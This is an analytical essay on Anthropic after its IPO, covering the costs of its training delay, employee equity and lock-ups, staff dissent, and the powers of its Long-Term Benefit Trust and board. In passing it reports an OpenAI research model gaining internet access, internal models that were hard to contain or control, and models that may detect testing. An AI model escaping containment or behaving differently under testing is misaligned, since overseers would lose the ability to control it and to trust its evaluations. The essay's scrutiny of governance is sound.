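The cost depends on how much of Anthropic's growth requires new models. At the third quarter's rate, losing six weeks of growth but no existing customers would cost the company about $1.6 billion. On the same assumptions, the pause in releases would cost about $800 million in its first month and more each month after that. Shareholders and customers waiting for better models would bear most of this. Both figures could easily be too high, because Anthropic can use the spare chips to serve its existing customers.

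### How much slower this makes AI

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay has a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

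The group has a computer model of how AI speeds up the development of later AI. It produces a wide range of possible dates for each milestone, and Lifland reports the median change. In the simulation, the pretraining run waits, but Anthropic's researchers, helped by AI systems, can still look for better methods and improve existing models, so they lose very little time. Lifland thinks the simulation somewhat underestimates the delay.

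He expects more from the waiting period, provided that Anthropic maintains it the whole time AI is taking over its own development. Gould and Bostock use the group's latest model to study the same question in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
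| 14-day wait | AI can do all AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI can do all AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

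These results all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so any error in it would affect the whole table. If new pretraining runs matter more to progress than the group assumes, the six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice than it appears.

The estimate also leaves out the main purpose of the delay, which was to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights. The repairs will be useful even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. But the estimate of two or three days shows that Anthropic may have given up little of its lead. Its next product could reach customers six weeks late while its research stays nearly on schedule.

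The 14-day wait may therefore be the larger sacrifice. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so it matters which model the researchers can use. However, they can still use the previous model, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The Straits Times sees the gap between that and Anthropic's 14 days as a sign of pressure from competition and investors. Olle Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, harshly criticises the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before humans lose control, six such waits would add 84 days. He objects most to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Lifland also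 wants a longer wait, but he calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and thinks the practice is useful.

### Self-interest and the timing

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was just a natural gap, since Anthropic might recently have finished pretraining some models and need its computing power for the later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose it if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the delay was a natural gap, because Anthropic hasn't published its training schedule.

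Even a real delay has commercial advantages. A thief who copied Claude's weights would have Anthropic's most valuable product, so better security protects shareholders as well as the public. Better filters reduce the chance that the government will again take a model off the market. A voluntary slowdown also makes Amodei a more convincing advocate for the law he proposed in the same essay.

He announced all this 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and wrote only that the company had "recently decided" on the training delay. If it decided before the sale, waiting to announce the delay avoided an awkward headline while it was looking for buyers. If it decided afterwards, it already had $107.3 billion of new money. Neither order of events shows bad faith, but an announcement in October would have been stronger evidence of independence. The shares were up about 8% in early trading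 on the morning of his announcement, and reached a record high that week.

### OpenAI paused too

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. OpenAI has no equivalent trust, and a non-profit foundation that owns a large part of the company chooses its directors.

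If a company without such a trust can stop training for 11 days, a short pause at Anthropic isn't good evidence that the trust, or an unusual devotion to safety, caused it. Almost any developer would want to stop after losing control of a model, because the next incident could be far more expensive. Anthropic's delay is more impressive in one respect, because Amodei says nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI's was more drastic, since it stopped work on its most capable models, while Anthropic put off starting a new run.

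Anthropic also had less to lose by waiting because of OpenAI's troubles. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimates that OpenAI lost about as much time that autumn as Anthropic has now given up. A company that delays after its main rival has slowed down may not fall behind.

### Revenue or the lead

Most of these decisions are consistent with both accounts of Anthropic. A company that uses money as a means to safety would refuse the Pentagon and hold back Mythos. But so might a company that wanted to be as valuable as possible in ten years. It would give up some of this year's revenue for a trusted name, loyal staff and better protection against imitators, and investors who are paying for future growth already think that way.

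Fewer decisions put the lead at risk. In 2022 Anthropic let a rival go first, before it had much to lose. The limits on employees' use of a frontier model must have slowed some research, but Anthropic hasn't said for how long. The 14-day wait could set Anthropic back a few weeks if it keeps to it and its rivals do nothing similar, and the training delay could set it back perhaps a few days. A company that cared only about winning would have avoided at least some of these sacrifices. But none since 2022 seems large enough to make Anthropic lose its place at the front.

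Amodei gave the reason in a remark quoted by Fortune (2026), saying that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company."

A sincere manager could agree with him. One of StanislavKrym's commenters supposes that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and perhaps 60% if a competitor does. If those numbers are right, Anthropic would be making a mistake by stopping alone. But nobody can measure either probability, and a manager with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares has a reason to believe the gap is large. If the competitor's chance were really 78%, it could be worth losing the lead for a delay that made Anthropic's own model only slightly safer. Nobody can therefore tell from Anthropic's reluctance to fall behind whether its leaders are biased or right.

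January may be a better test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If a rival releases a clearly better model over the winter and Anthropic still waits, it will give up a competitive position that it has protected in nearly every decision since 2022.

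## Share-based pay and what employees say

Amodei and the colleagues who will decide whether to extend that delay own billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic shares, and many of the researchers who advise them own millions. Critics suspect that pay on this scale keeps employees quiet about dangers they notice. Such pay could also make employees less likely to notice dangers, or drive away the people who worry most.

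### How the pay works

Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock options and restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes when it makes the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually staying long enough. Both vest over time, meaning that they gradually become the employee's. People who leave early normally lose whatever has not vested.

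*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees' options let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91, so a typical option was worth about $80 when the shares went on sale at $83. An option to buy at such a low price behaves almost exactly like a share, so its owner loses about a dollar for every dollar the share price falls.

At the offer price, the options and stock units together came to about $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates this average and explains why it doesn't show what any particular employee holds. Anthropic's prospectus gives only totals, and employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise their options, before any tax. None of the stock units, which account for about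 $85 billion, had met the length-of-service condition by the day of the listing, so more than a third of this wealth will reach employees only if they stay.

Holdings are also unequal, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. Cameron cites model-based estimates from Hill.com that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, up to 2,800 had more than $10 million, and 600 early employees had more than $100 million. If 2,800 is right, the other 2,500 employees would have at most $25 billion in total, and the 2,800 would have an average of at least $74 million each. The median employee would have roughly $10 million, less than a quarter of the headline figure. Early employees presumably hold many of the senior posts, so the people with the most influence over a decision to slow down would probably also lose the most money from it.

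Employees cannot yet access most of this money. After a listing, a "lock-up" stops insiders from selling their shares for a set time. Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026) and Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) give the main terms.

| When | Who can sell | How much | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Employees other than founders | up to 10% | Fore |
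| After the company's 2026 results | Employees other than founders | another 35% | Fore |
| By mid-May 2027, or sooner after first-quarter results | Most holders | the rest | Canelakes |
| Around mid-May 2027 | Founders | a portion | Canelakes |
| By mid-November 2027, or sooner after third-quarter results | Founders | the rest | Canelakes |

Suppose an engineer held awards worth $10 million at the offer price and sold a tenth of them on the first day. If an alarming safety report then cut the share price by a fifth, she would lose $1.8 million on the rest, more than four years' pay at the $400,000 that Karpf saw advertised for entry-level jobs. If she hoped to sell more after the annual results, she would have an extra reason to want no bad news this winter, when Anthropic must decide whether to extend its training delay and when to start releasing frontier models again.

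But a delay may not cost her anything. EconoTimes reported on the day of the listing that, according to the prospectus, safeguards against model theft had delayed frontier training by more than a month. The shares still opened 34% above the offer price. This was apparently the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, so attentive investors already knew about it. Employees may fear a fall in the share price that wouldn't happen, but that fear could still influence them.

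### The founders' pledge

The seven founders have far more at stake. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists between 232 million and 244 million shares for each of them, including some options and stock units. Each stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. When the share price moves by a dollar, Dario Amodei gains or loses about $240 million. He lost about $3.7 billion on paper between the market closes of 19 and 24 November, and had more than made it back by 3 December.

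All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would have been worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Fore quotes Amodei's January essay, in which he wrote that people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power". The pledge covers only the wealth. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders can keep a controlling vote even if they give away 98% of their shares.

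The founders are not obliged to keep the promise. Canelakes found that Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its S-1, and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. If they give everything they have pledged, each will still have about $4 billion at the offer price. Amodei has started by putting 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at that price, into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them.

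A sincere pledge to give away shares weakens a founder's personal financial motive to protect their price. If he means to keep a fifth of them, he loses only a fifth as much personal wealth when the price falls, and hardly anyone with $4 billion would notice the difference in daily life. But he still has a reason to care about the price, because he wants the other four-fifths to go to causes he supports. That wish may be harder to satisfy than a taste for luxury, because a malaria charity can use far more money to protect children than he could spend on himself.

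A 10% fall from the offer price would cut one founder's planned giving by about $1.6 billion, enough to save 320,000 people if a charity can save a life for $5,000. A generous founder would badly want to avoid that. But if the delay that caused the fall also lowered the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people on average. An altruist who judged the risk accurately would accept the delay. However, a founder can check the share price every morning, while nobody can measure such a small change in extinction risk, so he could easily underestimate the benefit of the delay without noticing.

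Giving the money away may make the bias harder to admit. Moore and colleagues suggested that people who know they argued for money don't need to believe what they said. A founder who has promised most of his fortune to charity will find it hard to see himself as arguing for money.

The value of employees' charitable gifts also depends on the share price. About half the staff are in a scheme where Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges to charity, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. If a longer-serving employee pledges shares worth $1 million, her causes should receive $4 million, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost them $400,000.

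Anthropic has also tied its Public Benefit Fund to the company's value. The fund received the 5% of stock on Amodei's list of costly decisions, and the board may add another 2% of the company whenever that value rises by 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reports that the baseline is the offer price, so the shares would have to reach about $124.50. On 3 December they traded at $122.14. Reaching the threshold would have let the board give about $42 billion more to good causes, which gives directors a charitable reason to hope that nothing upsets the market.

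Founders could break this link by selling the shares and investing the money broadly until they gave it away. Their charities would then lose little if Anthropic delayed a model. The lock-up prevents this for most of their shares until at least the spring.

### Two precedents at OpenAI

The staff revolt at OpenAI over Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 is one example of how shares might affect what employees say. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave. Staff were about to have a chance to sell shares in a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

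The employees had other reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, the board barely explained its decision, and few people want to be the one colleague who refuses. Almost everybody signed, so there were too few holdouts to tell whether employees with fewer shares were less likely to sign.

The second case involved a direct threat to employees' shares. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises.

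Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company. He said Anthropic was removing these terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who told Time that his colleagues had accepted the race as a fact, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had done pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) says his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

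Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any shares vest, and that Coxon left after four. If he had waited until November, he could have collected his first shares shortly before the listing and then published the same warning. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might have gained from Anthropic's embarrassment. But he criticised OpenAI just as harshly and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, which would hurt both companies.

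The prospect of shares didn't silence Coxon, but the shares he gave up had only been promised to him. Somebody with a fortune in vested shares faces a different choice. An early employee who resigned in protest would keep her vested shares, but her warning might reduce the value of a $100 million holding. Mills points out that other AI researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, so their shares had presumably vested.

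Coxon's testimony also partly helps Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had been a pretraining researcher for only four months and might not have seen every compromise, but he had no obvious reason to protect his former employer. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh noticed a similar distrust of rivals.

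Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Benton has since left for METR.

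Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He shared much of Coxon's alarm but not his remedy. The essay on pacing he had published a day earlier did not call for a halt. paddo complains that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little unfair, since the same essay committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, but Amodei could indeed agree about the danger without giving up his strategy.

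Hubinger took a bigger risk. Anthropic's own leaders have expressed the fear that AI could kill everyone, but an employee who says the company has no plan on track to prevent this, about six weeks before it publishes its S-1, gives investors a reason to worry. Still, the replies quoted in the press were all fairly general. It would be harder for a current employee to say that a particular model due for release next week was unsafe.

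### The July letter and the November fears

Employees of several AI companies had already signed a public statement on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the subscribers cite in their antitrust suit. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked for Anthropic and 330 for OpenAI.

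About a tenth of Anthropic's staff therefore signed, supplying nearly half the signatures. But Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and several of his co-founders also signed, so employees who signed were agreeing with their leaders. The signatories also asked for tools that could slow the whole industry, so Anthropic would not lose its position relative to its rivals. The letter is therefore very weak evidence that employees will oppose their managers. Even so, 267 people kept their names off the public list. Some may have worked for companies whose leaders hadn't signed, and others may have disliked publicity.

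The concerns reported in November were much more awkward for the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, but others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

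The report appeared on 24 November, when Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than a week and its employees couldn't yet sell most of theirs. Any who spoke to a reporter were risking their own money as well as their jobs. But sources of this kind usually speak anonymously, which suggests that speaking openly would have had consequences for them. Two dozen people across two companies also can't show how many of their colleagues agree with them.

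Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Outsiders don't know whether worried employees pushed for this. If they did, dissent inside the company can still change a decision that affects revenue.

### Who joins and who stays

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's employees had more money at stake than ever before, yet some of them said publicly that the company was not on track to make superintelligence safe. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that owning shares is enough to keep employees quiet.

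Open protest by departing employees is compatible with the idea that pay affects who works at Anthropic, because doubters such as Coxon leave while colleagues who agree with the company stay. If all the safety-minded employees took Bengio's advice and left, Anthropic would hear less dissent from its own staff just when outsiders heard more of it. One would therefore expect such protest if the company were gradually losing its doubters.

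Nolan reports, citing three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Fore says Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. This should discourage some applicants who mainly want to get rich, but it probably also favours those who already believe that a careful company should build frontier AI, and they are unlikely to be the first to ask whether the company should stop.

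Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that so much new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". It could also make some employees more independent. A researcher with $10 million in the bank can more easily afford to resign on principle than one with a mortgage and unvested shares. By late spring, when the lock-up ends for most of the staff, thousands of people could be in that position. Some will leave just because they can afford to retire. If many of those who leave say they had doubts all along, it will suggest the shares had kept them in their jobs, and Anthropic will have to judge its next models without these people.

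## The Long-Term Benefit Trust and other checks on management

If many of the doubters on Anthropic's staff leave next year, more will depend on whoever has formal power to make its managers wait. On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who gets to say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Ordinary investors can't, because the founders control the shareholder vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. This protects a cautious management very well from impatient investors, but it is much less clear whether anybody could stop managers who weren't cautious enough.

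### What a public benefit corporation may do

Courts rarely second-guess an ordinary company's business decisions, but directors who announced that they were giving up billions of dollars purely for humanity's sake would invite a shareholder lawsuit. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can say so openly, because the law in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires them to balance profit against the company's purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes this legal form as the first step in the company's design.

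The duty to balance leaves directors a lot of discretion. Delaware's statute protects them if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Holding a model back for three months of tests would easily meet this standard, and releasing it on schedule after one reassuring test very probably would too. Under the statute, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions, although that is the conflict Anthropic's critics worry about most.

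Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so pension funds could sue, and so could many employees once they hold enough actual shares. A member of the public who thinks a model endangers everyone cannot sue, even though the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity.

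PBC status allows Anthropic's directors to slow down but rarely requires them to. Shareholders have an equally weak case whether they think the company is too careless or too careful.

### A trust that gained power slowly

Anthropic added a second safeguard in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and elect some of its directors. The trust is a "purpose trust", which has an aim but no named beneficiaries, so no beneficiary can sue negligent trustees. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

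The trust's power came from a new class of stock, Class T, and grew in stages. The trust would be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027, or sooner if Anthropic raised enough money. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, obtained the company's charter from Delaware in November 2024 and wrote about it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Under the charter, the earlier date depended on when the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. By that November, Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion.

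Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman argued that this shareholder power could make the arrangement meaningless. Anthropic had not published the details, and had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

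Stein-Perlman's worry depended on figures that outsiders didn't have. If overruling the trust had required 95% of the votes, a few shareholders loyal to the trust could have protected it. If it had required 67%, and the founders and two large investors had together held that much, they could have overruled the trustees whenever they disagreed. He did not claim to know which figure was closer to the truth. He objected to Anthropic citing the trust as a reason for confidence while withholding the terms that would justify that confidence.

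The trust's conduct did little to reassure sceptics. It appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who had worked in the first Trump White House, followed in early 2026. On 14 April 2026 Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became the fourth, giving directors chosen by the trust a majority of the seven seats for the first time. Kreps resigned in May, ending that majority after less than two months.

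The seat was still empty in late October. Finding a director who understands AI and has no conflicting business interests is hard, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) presumes that Kreps left because of such a conflict. But the vacancy favoured management, because under the charter in force that autumn the chief executive broke ties on the board. With three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in any dispute between the two groups. The trustees would presumably have filled the seat faster if they had expected a serious dispute.

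### Who holds the votes since the share sale

For its public share sale, Anthropic had to file the trust agreement with its S-1, which answered some of Stein-Perlman's questions. The sale also gave the founders a special share of their own, which changed who could overrule the trust. The table combines information from the cover of the S-1 and Lichtenberg's account. "Economic rights" are rights to a share of the company's value, such as dividends.

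| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | One share, held by the Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for directors the trust does not choose | None |
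| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also the Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no general vote | None |

The founders own roughly 9% of the company but cast a majority of its general votes, and issuing more shares to the public can't remove that majority. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report, quotes the company's justification that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

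Founder control is fairly common. According to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's Class T is much more unusual, because most founders with special shares control the whole board, whereas Anthropic's founders have let somebody else choose most of the directors.

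*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. Four founders can therefore outvote all the investors combined, but if no majority of founders agreed about a delay, the investors would decide any shareholder vote on it.

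The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date. Once the Class F share is gone, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and the trust to run it once enough of them have gone.

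### Seven directors and one awkward seat

The trust elects four directors, and the founders' share determines the election of the other three. In late October those three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Before the sale, common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis and holders of preferred shares had elected Razavi.

The trust can't freely choose all four of its directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch, explains that one of them is a "designated" director. If the trust wants to appoint that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to an employee vote. The trust can fill only three of the seven seats by itself, the same number as the founders.

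Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice of directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to control board nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board, and this exemption allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

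The arrangement has a sensible purpose. The five trustees choose their own successors, so they could become eccentric or fall under somebody's influence, and employees are well placed to notice if a proposed director would be a disaster. But in a dispute, the trust's majority depends on the consent of a committee that includes a founder, or on the votes of employees who own a great deal of stock.

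### Who can overrule the trust, and who can defend it

Stein-Perlman had worried about big investors, but since the sale the concern has been the founders and employees, who Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 can overrule the trust together. The founders already hold a majority of the general shareholder vote, so to get rid of the trust they would mainly need the employees' agreement. That is a real obstacle because many employees joined Anthropic for its commitment to safety, though they also lose money when a release is late.

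If the trust were dissolved and someone with no commitment to the mission got hold of the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to KSL. But they would have the same wide discretion as any PBC's directors, and nobody independent would choose them.

The trust can also fail if it does nothing or if management ignores its rights. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) says that the voting trustees, the company and the founders' LLC can go to court to enforce the trust agreement. Outside shareholders can do so only if they have at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, have held them continuously for a year, and keep them until the case ends.

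Hardly anyone could meet those conditions. Ten per cent of the voting shares would cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but such partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. Smaller investors could band together, but they would all have to keep their shares through years of litigation. These conditions protect the trust from nuisance suits, but they also mean that if trustees, managers and founders were all content for the trust not to use its powers, no outsider could realistically force it to. Sharma notes that investors keep other legal remedies, so the 10% rule doesn't stop a shareholder from suing over the PBC duty or a misleading prospectus.

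### The trustees and what they know

In October 2026, the trust had four members and one vacant seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help lead GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, and Anthropic emphasises his role in the 2008 financial crisis. The newest member, Christopher Stubbs, is a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported his appointment five days before the company published its S-1.

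Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover the last three subjects well, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, was among the best-known alignment researchers, but he left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who had helped write an influential report on regulating frontier AI, became a trustee in January 2026 but was no longer listed as one by October.

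Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That description is fair, and a governance body may be the right kind to choose directors. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve for eight years while politicians constantly pressed it for lower interest rates. He may be better at recognising a captured board than someone who understands alignment research. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, Shah said the trust needed people who understood law and geopolitics, so the shift towards governance seems deliberate.

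Trustees' lack of technical background is a weakness when the question is technical. Suppose a model behaves well in tests, and Anthropic's researchers disagree about whether it is safe or has detected that it is being tested. The trustees will need advice, and most of the people who know the model well work for Anthropic. They could hire outside experts, and Stubbs has probably had more practice than most people at assessing unfamiliar technical claims for a client who must act on them. Still, a trust that gets its information from management will tend to share management's mistakes.

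The way trustees are chosen could also make them cautious about confrontation, because a trustee who annoyed the other trustees could lose the seat within a year. But unlike most company directors, trustees are not appointed by shareholders or executives.

### Who approves a risky model

The trust normally acts through the directors it elects and the advice it gives, but Anthropic's own safety rules require its approval in one case, so differing press accounts of what it can do to a model are compatible. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI points out that Anthropic says in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

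According to Sharma, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk report under the RSP is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder like the chief executive, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, which left both decisions to founders.

The exception applies when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models create much of it anyway. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve a report that relies on this argument so heavily. Anthropic chose this exception well, since its critics distrust the argument about careless rivals more than any other.

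However, management writes the report. Suppose testers find a 1% chance that a new model would help someone cause a catastrophe. Management needs the trust's approval if it argues that 1% is too high but a rival's model is just as bad. It doesn't need approval if it argues that Anthropic's safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Either argument might be sincere, but an executive who would rather not explain himself to the trustees has a reason to find the safeguards convincing. Whether a report relies "heavily" on the first argument is also ambiguous, which makes it easy for people to deceive themselves about the answer.

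An easy improvement would be to let the trust decide which kind of report it is reading. Sharma also asks who ensures that Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds, and who settles disagreements between management, the board and the trust.

Two other groups inside the company look at risk. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team analyses whether a model could help cyberattackers, and the results may lead the company to delay the model, restrict access or keep it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this work. In October its members were Liddell and Narasimhan. The trust appointed both, which is encouraging, though neither is an AI specialist. Narasimhan runs a drug company that can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the evidence.

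### Evaluators and state laws

Management, directors and trustees all depend on the same source for test results. The embedded evaluators Amodei has promised to admit could change that.

An outside tester who gets a finished model for a week can find faults in it, but can't see which experiments the company stopped halfway or decided not to run. Someone who works on site can see this, and so can apply the main lesson of the drug trials, which is to ask what a developer chose not to test.

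The evaluators can offer a second opinion but have no veto. The value of that opinion will depend on contractual terms such as who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they may publish a finding that Anthropic disputes. They would be a stronger check if they could take an alarming result straight to the trustees, who have the power to elect directors. The trustees would then have technical information that hadn't passed through management.

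State laws give outsiders some leverage too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and forbids them to punish whistleblowers. A company can be fined for breaking its published framework, which gives the RSP some legal force. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, and Anthropic has rewritten its own many times.

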